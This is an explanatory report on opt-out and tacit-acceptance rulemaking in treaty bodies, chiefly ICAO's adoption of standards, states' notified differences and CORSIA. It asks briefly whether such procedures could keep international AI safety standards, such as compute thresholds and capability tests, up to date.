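# Opt-out and tacit-acceptance rulemaking in aviation, shipping and health, and whether it could keep AI safety standards current

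## Why treaty rules fall behind, and what an opt-out procedure changes

Under an opt-out procedure, an adopted international rule binds every party that does not refuse it by a deadline. Governments use this procedure mostly for technical rules that need frequent revision, because the ordinary method, in which each state formally accepts each change, can take a decade or more. Three United Nations agencies rely on it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with 193 member states, sets standards for civil aviation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is responsible for more than 50 treaties and agreements on ship safety, marine pollution and liability for damage. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to diseases that may cross borders. The procedure is also a candidate for international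 standards on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which would need revising at least as often.

### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how states give that consent. Negotiators first adopt a text, either with the agreement of every state that helped to draft it or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. Governments then sign. For most treaties with many members, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound.

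A state becomes bound by a treaty through ratification. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal instrument of consent, and the government deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's records. According to the IMO's *Conventions*, an overview of how shipping treaties work, this step dates from an age of slow communications, when governments wanted to check that their envoys had not exceeded their instructions. States now use the time before ratification to pass legislation and meet constitutional requirements. The treaty enters into force, becoming law for the states that have ratified it, once the condition set in its text is met, commonly a certain number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent first.

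An amendment goes through all of this again. In law it is a new agreement among the parties (the states that the treaty already binds), and unless the treaty provides otherwise, it does not bind a party that does not join it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for government lawyers, describes the normal arrangement, known as explicit acceptance, in which a party must deposit a new instrument for each amendment. The number of acceptances needed tends to rise as more states join a treaty. Early shipping conventions usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, which, as the IMO points out, was normally more states than it had taken to bring the convention into force. A treaty that started with 25 ratifications and grew to 150 parties would need 100 acceptances for an amendment. For treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, the number needed can change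 while acceptances are still coming in, because the Secretary-General calculates the two-thirds from the current number of parties, including those that joined after the vote on the amendment.

### Ten years for four seats

ICAO's own constitution shows how long this can take. In 2016 many members wanted more states on its governing Council, for better balance. On 1 October the Assembly, where all members sit, approved an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a) of the Convention* (2022) only replaces "thirty-six" with "forty" in one sentence. A second protocol, which the UK government (2022) published alongside it, raised the membership of the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, from nineteen to twenty-one. The Assembly's President and ICAO's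 Secretary General signed both protocols on 6 October 2016. Each needed 128 ratifications, about two-thirds of the membership.

The Dutch government's treaty database lists the date of every ratification of the Council protocol (Verdragenbank, *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a) of the Convention*). Sweden ratified first, in May 2017, and 53 states had ratified by the end of 2019. Only five more followed in 2020, and Iceland's ratification in July 2021 marked the halfway point. Although the Assembly had recommended that states ratify "most urgently", ICAO did not mark the hundredth ratification until August 2024. Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify both protocols on 12 June 2026, and ICAO announced that they had taken effect at once, nine years and eight months after signature. Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye won the four new seats in November 2026 (Gibertini, 2026,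 *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*).

The change probably took a decade because well over a hundred governments each had to find time for a measure about committee seats in Montréal, rather than because they opposed it. ICAO's appeals to its members were about speed. Japan ratified four weeks after the change had already happened. The United States, China and Russia were still not on the list by then, and the list doesn't show whether they were reluctant or indifferent. A safety rule might get more attention, but other changes to the convention have also been slow. The foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) records that a protocol adding an authentic Russian text, signed in September 1977, came into force in September 1999. It also lists the previous enlargements of the Council and the Commission as adopted but not yet in force.

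The 2016 text also legally takes effect only for the states that have ratified it, even though the Council cannot have forty seats for some states and thirty-six for others. This makes little practical difference when the amendment only changes the size of a committee. If it changed a rule about equipment or inspections, two sets of rules would be in force at once, one for the states that had ratified it and one for those that had not.

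### The procedure in four steps

ICAO does not change its technical standards this way. They take effect within months of a Council vote, by an opt-out procedure. Details vary a good deal from one organisation to another, but the core is the same:

1. **Adoption.** A body that the treaty names votes on the new rule, or agrees on it by consensus.
2. **Notice.** The organisation sends the text to every party, with a deadline for refusing it.
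3. **Silence as consent.** A party that does not want the rule must say so before the deadline. A party that does nothing has accepted.
4. **Entry into force.** On the set date the rule becomes law for every party that has not refused, unless enough of them have refused to stop it altogether.

If a busy ministry never reviews an amendment, its inaction counts in practice as a vote against under explicit acceptance, but as a vote in favour under an opt-out procedure. Under opt-out, the states that object have to draft a formal notice. The IMO calls its version tacit acceptance and says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

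An opt-out procedure saves time only at the ratification stage. Governments must still agree on a text first, and if the body adopts rules only by unanimity, a single state can block a proposal at that stage, as before.

### Collective block and individual exit

A refusal under an opt-out procedure can count towards a collective block, which stops the rule for everyone if enough parties refuse, or work as an individual exit, which exempts only the refusing party.

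Many procedures let states block an amendment collectively or opt out of it individually. The Council of Europe's *Tacit acceptance / Opting out clauses* (2017), a paper for a committee of that 46-member human rights organisation, describes a clause that several of its treaties use for technical appendices. An amendment fails if one-third of the parties object; otherwise it enters into force for those that did not object. In a treaty with 45 parties, 15 objections would block the amendment, while 14 would leave it binding on the other 31. Aviation and shipping also allow both kinds of refusal, but with different thresholds for blocking. ICAO requires objections from a majority of states, and the main shipping treaties require them from roughly a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage. The health regulations allow only individual opt-outs.

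How many objections it takes to block a change matters as much as whether silence counts as consent. A 1998 protocol to the European Convention on Transfrontier Television was to enter into force after two years of silence, but one party's objection was enough to suspend it for everybody until that party changed its mind. France objected, then accepted in February 2002, and the protocol entered into force on 1 March, three and a half years after it had opened for acceptance. Three health protocols of 1983 also allowed a single objection to stop automatic entry into force, but nobody objected, and all three took effect on 1 January 1985. When one objection is enough to block a change, every party still has a veto, so an opt-out procedure speeds up only the changes that nobody opposes.

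Individual exit avoids that problem but creates another, because the parties may end up under different rules. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, quantify this by treating a treaty as a set of relations between pairs of states. A treaty with six parties has fifteen pairs. If one party stays out of an amendment, the old text still governs five of them. If two stay out, it governs nine, so a third of the parties can keep the old text in force for most pairs. They also cite the 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, whose parties had added 20 substances to its original list of 12. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

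### Consent in advance

States consent to opt-out rulemaking when they ratify the parent treaty, which gives a body the power to make rules this way, even if they never expressly approve each rule. The Vienna Convention allows a state to express consent by signature, by ratification "or by any other means if so agreed", and its default rules on amendment apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise. A state that ratifies the Chicago Convention therefore consents to its article on new standards. The Council of Europe paper also concludes that no rule of international law requires a state's consent to be express.

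Bélanger and Morin distinguish control, a state's ability to stop a treaty from changing for anyone, from consent, its ability to keep a change from applying to itself. When a majority can adopt changes but individual states can opt out, each state loses control but keeps consent. If states can block a change collectively but can't opt out individually, an outvoted state has only the consent it gave when it joined the treaty, plus the right to leave if the treaty allows it.

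The answer is sound in law, but a right to refuse is of little use to a ministry with nobody to study the notices, and some legal scholars worry that states with small diplomatic services will be bound by default. Richer governments have had doubts too. In 1988 a Council of Europe committee considered adding opt-out provisions to the organisation's model treaty clauses. Several delegations stressed how extraordinary such procedures were, and opposition from member states kept the provisions out.

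Advance consent is also limited to states that have ratified the parent treaty. An opt-out procedure can spare states from ratifying each later amendment, but they must first ratify the treaty itself.

### Why the technical rules sit in annexes

States are more willing to consent in advance when they know roughly what they are consenting to. Treaties therefore tend to keep institutions and basic duties in the main articles, which change by ratification, and technical detail in annexes, which can change faster. For example, the number of seats on ICAO's Council is set in an article, while its aviation standards are in annexes. Drafters sometimes make this division explicit. In the negotiations on a plastics treaty, Bangladesh's *Article 24* proposed that any annex adopted after the treaty's entry into force be limited to "scientific, technical, procedural, or administrative matters".

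Bélanger and Morin collected 491 amendment procedures from a survey of 691 environmental treaties. Just over 54 percent of the procedures gave every party a veto over the adoption of an amendment or its entry into force. Among the procedures that applied only to annexes, 53 percent let a majority adopt a change and a reluctant minority stay out of it. Bélanger and Morin argue that this is because differing obligations do less harm in a list of quotas or technical standards than in the core of a treaty. Treaties that let a majority adopt amendments and a minority stay out had been amended 2.75 times on average, against 0.87 and 0.62 for the two veto designs. The whole gap cannot be attributed to the procedure, because the more flexible treaties were also much larger, with a median of 38 parties against 8 and 13. The category also includes both procedures in which a state must opt in and those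 in which it must opt out.

### The question for AI

An agreement on AI safety would soon run into this problem, because its most useful rules would probably have to be specific, such as an amount of computing power above which a developer must test a model before release, or a list of tests for dangerous abilities. Such rules go out of date quickly. Developers learn to get the same ability out of less computing power, and a test stops distinguishing between models once they all get top marks. If every correction needed a new round of ratifications, the rule in force could be years behind current models. If it needed unanimity, any one state could block every update, including a state whose own companies gained from the delay. An opt-out procedure with majority adoption would address both problems, but one country opting out would matter more than it does in aviation or shipping. Few countries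 are home to the developers of the most capable models, so losing one could make a rule much less effective. It is also unclear whether those countries would accept such a procedure. In Bélanger and Morin's data, which end in 2015, treaties that included the United States or Russia tended to use the strictest veto procedures. Treaties that included China tended to use majority adoption with a right to opt out, partly because China had mostly joined large agreements, where that design is common.

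## Aviation: how ICAO adopts a standard, followed through one amendment

ICAO constantly amends its technical rules, and no state ratifies the amendments. It manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) across 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and six sets of more detailed operating procedures. They cover most of the technical side of international flying, including pilots' licences, the airworthiness of aircraft, airports, air traffic control and accident investigation. A Standard is mandatory, and a state that cannot follow one has to notify ICAO. *Making SARPs*, a guide from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes a Recommended Practice as highly desirable but optional.

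In April 2025 the ICAO Council adopted Amendment 54 to Annex 11, which covers air traffic services and their use of weather information. The amendment improved the definition of a "meteorological authority" and added one for a "meteorological service provider", because more and more states separate the two roles. It also updated references to match a new ICAO document on weather procedures. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025), the letter notifying governments of the change, lists no expected cost for industry and minimal cost for states. Governments had little reason to object, so the amendment's timetable gives a fair idea of how long the procedure takes when no one opposes it.

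### The legal machinery

The power to make SARPs comes from four provisions of the Chicago Convention. In Article 37, states promise to work together towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules and give ICAO the task of adopting standards and amending them as necessary. The article lists eleven subjects, from communications systems to aircraft in distress, and then adds any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. That last clause lets ICAO take up a new technical subject without amending the treaty. Its most recent annex, for example, covers safety management, which is not on the 1944 list.

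Under Article 54(l), the Council adopts the SARPs, designates them as annexes "for convenience", and notifies every state. The Council had 36 member states when it adopted Amendment 54.

Under Article 90, two-thirds of ICAO's Council must vote for an annex to adopt it, at a meeting called for that purpose. Ordinary Council decisions need only a majority of its members. The article gives no separate threshold for amendments. The Council then submits the text to all the contracting states (the parties to the convention). An annex or amendment takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of those states register their disapproval in the meantime (the collective block).

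Two-thirds of the 36-member Council, or 24 governments, could adopt Amendment 54 for everyone, while a majority of ICAO's 193 members, or 97, would have had to object in writing to stop it. In the enlarged Council of 40, two-thirds is 27. The Assembly must elect a Council that adequately represents the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and every major region. A text that two-thirds of the Council supports will therefore usually have many of the biggest aviation powers behind it already.

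Article 38 lets an individual state opt out of a standard. The state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds it impracticable to comply fully, or if it considers a different rule necessary. ICAO calls such a notice a difference. The state decides whether compliance is impracticable, and the article does not require the Council to approve the exemption. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days from adoption to give notice or indicate what action it proposes to take. The Council must then immediately inform all the other states.

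### Who does the work

Governments vote on a standard near the end of the process, after technical specialists have spent years on it. A proposal can come from a state, from an international organisation such as IFATCA, or from within ICAO. The Air Navigation Commission decides whether to take it on, and normally accepts it by approving a "job card" that describes the problem, the steps for solving it and a timeline. Complex subjects then go to one of the Commission's panels of technical experts, some nominated by international organisations. For simpler subjects, ICAO's staff may set up a smaller study group. A panel works on its text, in meetings and by correspondence, until it reaches a consensus. Amendment 54 came out of the fifth meeting of the Meteorology Panel.

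The Commission still had nineteen members on 1 October 2026, according to ICAO. States nominate them and the Council appoints them for three years, but they are supposed to act as independent experts, not as delegates. The United States, China and Russia each had a nominee among the nineteen. Some smaller countries share a nominee. Eight European states, including Austria, Ireland and Portugal, jointly chose one commissioner. The Commission typically holds three nine-week sessions a year, each with a three-week recess in the middle. It has recommended the contents of 17 of the 19 annexes.

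The Commission reviews each proposal twice. Its preliminary review normally covers only controversial points that need attention before ICAO sends the text out. States and international organisations then usually have three months to comment. ICAO's staff analyse the replies, and the Commission settles the wording in its final review and recommends the text to the Council. Every government has therefore had a chance to ask for changes before the Council votes.

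### Three years for two definitions

ICAO's letter on Amendment 54 gives the date of each stage:

| Date | Stage | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2022 | Preliminary review by the Air Navigation Commission | – |
| 26 January 2023 | Letter asking states and organisations for comments | 63 |
| 13 June 2024 | Final review by the Commission | 504 |
| 2 April 2025 | Adoption by the Council | 293 |
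| 4 August 2025 | Deadline for disapprovals, and entry into force | 124 |
| 27 October 2025 | Deadline for notifying differences | 84 |
| 27 November 2025 | Applicability: states must apply the new text | 31 |

The whole process took 1,099 days, or about three years. The Commission and the Council took 860 of those days, about two years and four months, to move from preliminary review to adoption. ICAO says an initial proposal typically takes "approximately two years" to reach adoption, though it can adjust this depending on the subject's nature and priority. Amendment 54 took longer than that even without counting the panel's work before November 2022. IFATCA also gives a figure of about two years, but at one point applies it to the whole period from preliminary review to applicability. By that measure, the amendment took about a year longer than usual.

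The longest gap was the 504 days between the consultation letter and the final review. If states had the usual three months to reply, their comments were due by late April 2023, and the Commission made its final decision more than thirteen months later. ICAO does not explain the delay in its letter. The most likely reason is that Amendment 54 was a by-product of a larger reform. ICAO was moving material on weather services from Annex 3 to the new procedures document, which it planned to publish in the last quarter of 2025, and there was little point in updating Annex 11's references before that document was ready.

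After adoption, Amendment 54 roughly followed ICAO's standard schedule. IFATCA describes three months for states to disapprove, one more month of preparation before an amendment takes effect, and normally another four months before it becomes applicable. ICAO sent its letter about Amendment 54 on 17 April 2025, fifteen days after the vote, which left governments 109 days to disapprove. They then had 115 days between entry into force and applicability to change their own regulations and train staff. ICAO has also set a common applicability date in November for all its documents to limit the number of separate changes in a year, so an amendment that misses one November may have to wait for the next.

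Amendment 54 took 1,099 days, which is fast compared with the decade that ICAO's members needed to ratify four new Council seats. The opt-out stage, from adoption to entry into force, took only 124 of those days, or 11 percent. Drafting, consultation and review before the vote took 78 percent, so a shorter deadline for refusals would have saved little time. A body that wanted to update its rules every year would have to speed up the expert work and the consultation.

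### Disapproving a rule and departing from it

ICAO's letter asked governments for two replies, on separate forms with different deadlines. The form for disapprovals was due before 4 August 2025. A disapproval is a vote under Article 90 to stop the amendment from taking effect in any state. Governments that approved did not need to return the form, and ICAO told them it would treat silence as not disapproving. The Council lets states disapprove of part of an amendment, so a majority could strike out one provision and let the rest take effect.

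Governments had to return the form for differences before 27 October, listing any differences that would exist on 27 November between their own regulations or practices and Annex 11. The form covered the whole annex, including every earlier amendment, so each new amendment also prompts states to update their old notices. For each difference, a government had to identify the exact paragraph, describe the difference, give its reasons and, if it planned to comply later, state by what date.

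A government might need to send either form without the other. One that welcomed the new definitions but needed another year to put them into its regulations would file only a difference. Another might think the definitions a mistake but already follow them at home, so it would disapprove and have no difference to report. In its letter, ICAO therefore warned governments that a disapproval does not count as a notice of differences. A government that disapproved, found itself in the minority and filed no difference would be bound by the new text.

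Governments can also settle the two questions at different times. In 2020, the European Commission proposed positions for EU countries to take on several amendments ICAO was considering. For one of them, on communications equipment, it also proposed a separate position for after the vote, which was to notify compliance in reply to ICAO's letter (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)218*, 2020).

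ICAO's legal term for the result is "conditional binding force". A Standard binds each state except to the extent that the state has notified a difference. A state that departs from one paragraph of Annex 11 remains bound by all the others. The chance to block Amendment 54 ended on 4 August, but states can still notify differences after that date. ICAO asked governments to report the differences that would exist in November 2025 and any further ones that arose "thereafter". A state whose practice changes in 2030 can file a difference then, and Article 38 requires it to.

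This lets a state opt out more freely in aviation than under an ordinary opt-out procedure, where a party that stays silent until the deadline can no longer refuse. In practice, a Standard is a default rule with a duty to disclose any departure from it. ICAO says the duty exists for safety, because pilots, airlines and air traffic services need to know where national practice differs from the annexes. The system therefore depends on states sending accurate notices, but ICAO's Council and Assembly have repeatedly found that the notices are not as timely or current as they should be.

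ICAO's deadline for reporting differences also departs from the convention's. The convention's sixty days from the adoption of Amendment 54 ended on 1 June 2025, but ICAO asked for differences by 27 October, 208 days after adoption. The later date is more sensible, because on 1 June governments still had two months left to disapprove the amendment, and nobody could yet be certain that it would take effect.

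### Has a majority ever disapproved?

There seems to be no recorded case of a majority of states disapproving an ICAO amendment. Neither ICAO nor IFATCA mentions one when describing how ICAO makes standards, though neither says outright that it has never happened.

The response to Amendment 54 suggests why a block is so unlikely. ICAO's consultation drew 79 replies, 5 from international organisations and 74 from states, which is 38 percent of the membership. Even if all 74 states had opposed the amendment and later sent in disapprovals, they would have been 23 short of the 97 needed. To block an amendment, opponents would have to mobilise many governments that had not commented on the draft, within about three and a half months.

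Governments would also have little reason to try to block a standard together. A government that dislikes a technical standard can ask for changes while the panel is drafting it, comment during the consultation, or lobby members of the Council before the vote. If that fails, it can file a difference and keep its own rule, which is easier than persuading 96 other governments to join it in a block. The lack of a successful block is therefore weak evidence that states agree with everything the Council adopts.

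### When ICAO is in a hurry

ICAO can adopt a standard much faster after a disaster. The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in March 2014 led to demands for better tracking of airliners. According to ICAO, the Air Navigation Commission considered a proposal to amend Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, on 29 January 2015. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) reported that the Council had adopted it by 9 December. The tracking standard took less than eleven months from the Commission's first review to adoption, compared with 28 months for the weather definitions.

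The new rule, Amendment 39, required airlines to track large passenger aircraft at least every fifteen minutes on certain flights, including those over oceans. It applied to commercial aircraft with more than 19 seats and a maximum take-off weight above 59,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). ICAO (2020) also lists a general duty for every operator to be able to track its aircraft throughout its area of operations.

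The amendment's faster adoption did not make it apply sooner. It took effect in March 2016, but the Council set 8 November 2018 as the date of applicability, presumably to give airlines time to install equipment and arrange tracking services. That date was four years and eight months after the aircraft disappeared and three years and nine months after the Commission's first review, a longer period than the whole process for Amendment 54. An opt-out procedure can turn a text into law within months, but those who must follow it may still need years to prepare.

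Rules that need little preparation can apply much sooner. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, because they can catch fire. The ban took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. ICAO (2016) described it as an interim measure while work continued on a packaging standard, which was then expected by 2018. Airlines can comply with a ban of this kind without designing or buying anything new.

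The Council moved faster still in 2026, when it restricted power banks. According to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*, a fire that probably started in a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment destroyed an aircraft in January 2025. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel analysed the problem at a meeting from 6 to 10 October 2025. On 27 March 2026 the Council approved a limit of two power banks per person and a ban on recharging them on board, with an exception for power banks that crew need for work. Both rules took effect that day, 168 days after the panel's meeting ended.

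The Council could do this because it changed the Technical Instructions, a detailed rulebook that supplements the annex on dangerous goods, rather than the annex itself (ICAO, *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods*, 2026). An annex amendment would normally have given states three months to disapprove and several more to prepare. The power bank rules were approved without that interval, which made the process faster but removed the states' chance to block the rules before they applied. Under this arrangement, an annex sets out the broad duties, and the details that change most often go in a supplementary document that the Council can revise at once.

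Even so, the rules came fourteen months after the fire. The Lufthansa Group and South Korea, among others, had already begun to restrict power banks on flights, according to Reuters' *UN aviation agency limits use of power banks to two per passenger*. One of ICAO's aims was to make restrictions more uniform around the world, since a passenger changing planes could by then face different limits on each flight.

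## Aviation: what happens when states depart from a standard

A state that departs from an ICAO Standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference, but many states never do. If a state's rules or inspectors fall too far short, other countries may turn away its airlines.

### Stricter, different or weaker

ICAO asks states to put each difference into one of three categories. Recent examples come from the European Union, whose governments agreed in October 2025 on a list of differences for all 27 member states to file. The list concerns the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines buy carbon credits to make up for growth in the sector's emissions. ICAO put the scheme's rules in Annex 16, on environmental protection. The definitions below come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which summarises ICAO's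 guidance. The examples for categories A and C also appear in the final *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2090* (2025), from the Council of the European Union.

| Category | How the national rule compares | EU example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stricter than the Standard, or an extra duty that ICAO does not impose | ICAO lets airlines choose among five ways of measuring fuel use. EU law allows all but small emitters only two. |
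| B | Different in character, or another means of compliance | ICAO wants both the airline and its independent verifier to send in the emissions report. EU law asks only the airline to do so. |
| C | Less protective, partly implemented or missing | EU law exempts some flights from monitoring that ICAO's rules cover, such as research flights and public service routes. |

The B example appears only in the Commission's draft. EU governments left it out of the final decision without giving a reason, though a member state may still file it on its own.

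A long list of differences is not a sign of disobedience. A government also has to report rules that are stricter than ICAO's, because foreign airlines flying into its territory may have to meet them. It can be stricter than ICAO on one paragraph of an annex and laxer on the next, as the EU is on emissions monitoring.

### Departures that nobody reports

ICAO has never had a full picture of where its members depart from the Standards. In 2013 its Council presented a study of the problem to the Assembly. The resulting paper, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, called the state of reporting "far from satisfactory". The evidence came from ICAO's safety audits, in which inspectors check whether a government can supervise its own aviation industry. More than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to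 ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019). That figure is well over a decade old because it comes from the audits that prompted the study.

The 2013 paper mentions a significant rise in the number of differences on file but gives no total. A total would be hard to interpret, since it would rise both when states reported more honestly and when they complied less. Nobody knows how many differences go unreported. Counting them would mean comparing the laws of 193 states with some 12,000 provisions, about 2.3 million comparisons, and repeating the work after each amendment.

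Most of the causes ICAO found were mundane. Many aviation authorities had not made anyone responsible for checking national law against new amendments, and 52 percent of the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Officials who worked in a language other than ICAO's six had to translate the text before they could compare it with their own rules. Newer Standards often specify the result but not the method, which makes a mismatch harder to spot. The paper also conceded that aviation might be a lower national priority than health, education and poverty.

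ICAO was partly at fault. It used to print the differences in paper supplements to each annex, and in some instances these came out an average of 22 months after the amendment became applicable, with the slowest taking 45 months. A pilot or airline relying on a supplement could have been reading about rules that no longer existed. ICAO thought the delay had also discouraged states from reporting differences at all, and it has since urged them to use an electronic filing system.

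Wealthy governments with plenty of lawyers also report late. The second edition of the CORSIA rules became applicable on 1 January 2024. EU governments did not agree on which differences from those rules to report until 10 October 2025, and they gave themselves two more months to file them. They explained that the EU had first needed to finish its own legislation. The notices they had agreed on in 2018 for the first edition still stood in the meantime, but the Chicago Convention requires immediate notice.

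ICAO's "effective implementation" score is the share of audit questions that a state answers satisfactorily, such as whether it has an adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a way of making airlines fix faults. The worldwide average was between 65 and 70 percent in the early 2020s, but this does not mean that states follow two-thirds of the Standards. A country with excellent inspectors could score far above that average despite having dozens of openly declared differences. A country that had copied every annex into its law would score badly if it had nobody to enforce it.

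### Dates that states could not meet

Some departures result from ICAO's own timetable. In *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a paper for the 2022 Assembly that Thailand co-sponsored, the United States complained that some recent applicability dates were "not achievable from the outset". Its examples were automatic tracking of aircraft in distress, 25-hour cockpit voice recorders, electronic personnel licences, and performance requirements for communication and surveillance equipment.

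Distress tracking shows why a deadline based on the urgency of a risk may leave too little time to comply. Manufacturers have to design a device and fit it to aircraft, regulators have to write requirements and work out how to enforce them, and somebody has to build the central database that receives the positions of aircraft in trouble. These steps depend on one another. The pandemic then made things worse by disrupting supply chains. The United States thought the underlying mistake was adopting such Standards without properly estimating how complicated they would be to carry out.

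A state that misses a Standard's deadline can file a Category C difference and say when it expects to comply. This works well enough when only a few states are late. But when the required equipment is not on sale anywhere, most member states miss the deadline, and their notices do little more than show that the Standard came too early.

In a 2013 paper, ICAO had already acknowledged that frequent amendments were hard to keep up with, especially those that required money or industrial arrangements, and announced work on more practical applicability dates. It also asked the Assembly to agree that states should have enough time, that the Council should consider feasibility before adopting an amendment, and that no annex should change more than once a calendar year. The Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject that year. Nine years later, the United States reported that the problem had persisted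 and that ICAO was still handling it case by case. Changing an applicability date after publication requires another amendment.

The two governments asked the Assembly to order a study of the causes and suggested some remedies. ICAO could identify what a new Standard depends on before setting the date. It could split a broad Standard into several narrow ones with staggered dates, or issue a new rule as a Recommended Practice first and make it binding once states had tried it. Starting with a Recommended Practice would reduce the number of differences, but it would leave the safety problem to voluntary action for longer.

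### What limits the right to depart

A government can choose to file a difference, but other states may then refuse to recognise its certificates and licences. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. A Category A difference does not affect this recognition, but if a state files a Category C difference on, say, the medical examination for pilots, those pilots may lose their automatic right to fly abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40, a licence that falls short must carry a note of the shortfall, and its holder needs permission from every country entered.

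The United States and the EU have turned this principle into standing programmes. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards for safety oversight. If an authority fails, the airlines it oversees may continue their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American carriers may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was under these restrictions from May 2021 until September 2023, although the finding concerned its regulator and not the safety of any particular airline. The EU can go further and use its air safety list to ban every airline that a country certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and did not clear the last of them until 2018.

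Neither programme punishes a state for filing a difference. Weak oversight triggers the restriction, whether or not the government has admitted to it. Still, a frank notice shows foreign regulators where to look, which may be another reason why so many notices are never filed. In 2013 ICAO proposed making information on differences easier to find, along with a means of preventing its misuse.

The pressure is also uneven. It works on countries whose airlines need to reach American or European airports, but hardly at all on the United States and the EU, since few governments could do without their carriers. A state with a large market can therefore depart from a Standard at much less risk than a state with a small one.

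Under Article 12, states have no right to depart from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. These rules cover how aircraft fly and manoeuvre, for instance which of two converging aircraft must give way. Within its own airspace, each state makes these rules itself and promises to keep them as close to ICAO's as possible. A government that loses the vote on a change may therefore keep the old rule at home, but its aircraft must follow the new one over the high seas. This means that two-thirds of the Council can make rules that bind every airline over most of the planet's surface, unless a majority of ICAO's members disapprove the change in time.

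States accept this partly because two aircraft approaching each other over the Atlantic could collide if they followed different rules about who turns. Article 12 is also narrow in scope and does not cover pilots' licences, equipment or emissions.

ICAO's rules for flight over the high seas are the only ones from which no state can opt out. ICAO has no patrols there, so enforcement depends on national governments and their prosecutors. Each government must make sure that aircraft on its register obey the rules wherever they are, ICAO's Chunyu Ding told a legal seminar covered by Caribbean Focus. Ding said that states should therefore set specific penalties for violations and develop enforcement procedures. In October 2026 ICAO's Legal Committee endorsed guidance and a web-based tool to help them, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes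 in civil aviation* (2026), but neither is binding.

### CORSIA, where governments disagreed about the aim

Most ICAO Standards deal with problems that every government wants to solve, but CORSIA puts a cost on airlines for the sake of the climate, and several of the largest states objected to how it shared that cost. ICAO's Assembly agreed on the scheme in 2016 and its Council adopted the detailed Standards in 2018.

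An airline's offsetting requirement is its own emissions on the covered routes multiplied by a growth factor for the whole sector. The growth factor is the share of the sector's emissions above a baseline. GreenAir News reported that the 2024 baseline was 85 percent of 2019 emissions on those routes, or about 305.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the sector had emitted 350 million tonnes, the factor would have been 12.7 percent, and an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes would have had to buy credits for 1.27 million.

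CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. If a country stays out, every airline is exempt on routes to and from it, including airlines from countries that have joined. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026), 134 countries will take part from January 2027, up from 88 in 2021. That is 69 percent of ICAO's members, but both countries take part in only 48 percent of the possible pairs of members. The share of emissions covered is much higher because the busiest countries are among the 134. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, expects coverage of about 85 percent from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026).

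Offsetting is voluntary for states until the end of 2026, so a government that disliked it could decline to take part rather than file a difference. That is probably why the strongest objections came as reservations, which are statements that a state does not accept all or part of a resolution. Five states entered reservations when the Assembly updated its resolution on CORSIA in 2019. ICAO's *Summary Listing of Reservations to Resolutions A40-18 and A40-19* shows that Russia reserved on the whole text. China objected to the title and to fourteen of the operative paragraphs, India to eight, Venezuela to three and Brazil to two.

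The listing gives paragraph numbers but no legal grounds. The Chinese and Indian position rests on a political argument long made in climate talks, that countries which industrialised early should carry more of the burden. A reservation to an Assembly resolution does not legally release a state from the Standards in Annex 16. To be released from them, the state would have to notify a difference under Article 38.

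China also tried to change the scheme from within. In 2022 it proposed that each state write its own rules for carrying out CORSIA in a national plan, subject to a technical review by ICAO. That would have turned a common Standard into something closer to the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which countries set their own targets. China's tone had softened by the Assembly of autumn 2025. ATAG's *ICAO Assembly/42* (2025), a report by an aviation industry coalition, quotes a Chinese statement that the country was willing to "reduce the scope of our reservations" because the new resolutions offered more support and better reflected its concern for fairness. ICAO (2025) recorded no reservations to either climate resolution during the session.

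In 2027, offsetting becomes mandatory for states that had more than 0.5 percent of international air traffic in 2018, and for any others needed to bring the total to 90 percent. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries stay exempt unless they volunteer. Aslam (2026), in *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*, expects China, India and Brazil to join for the first time. A large state that still refuses to make its airlines buy credits will have to file a difference or openly break the rule, so the change will test whether large states follow the Standards, which the voluntary years could not do.

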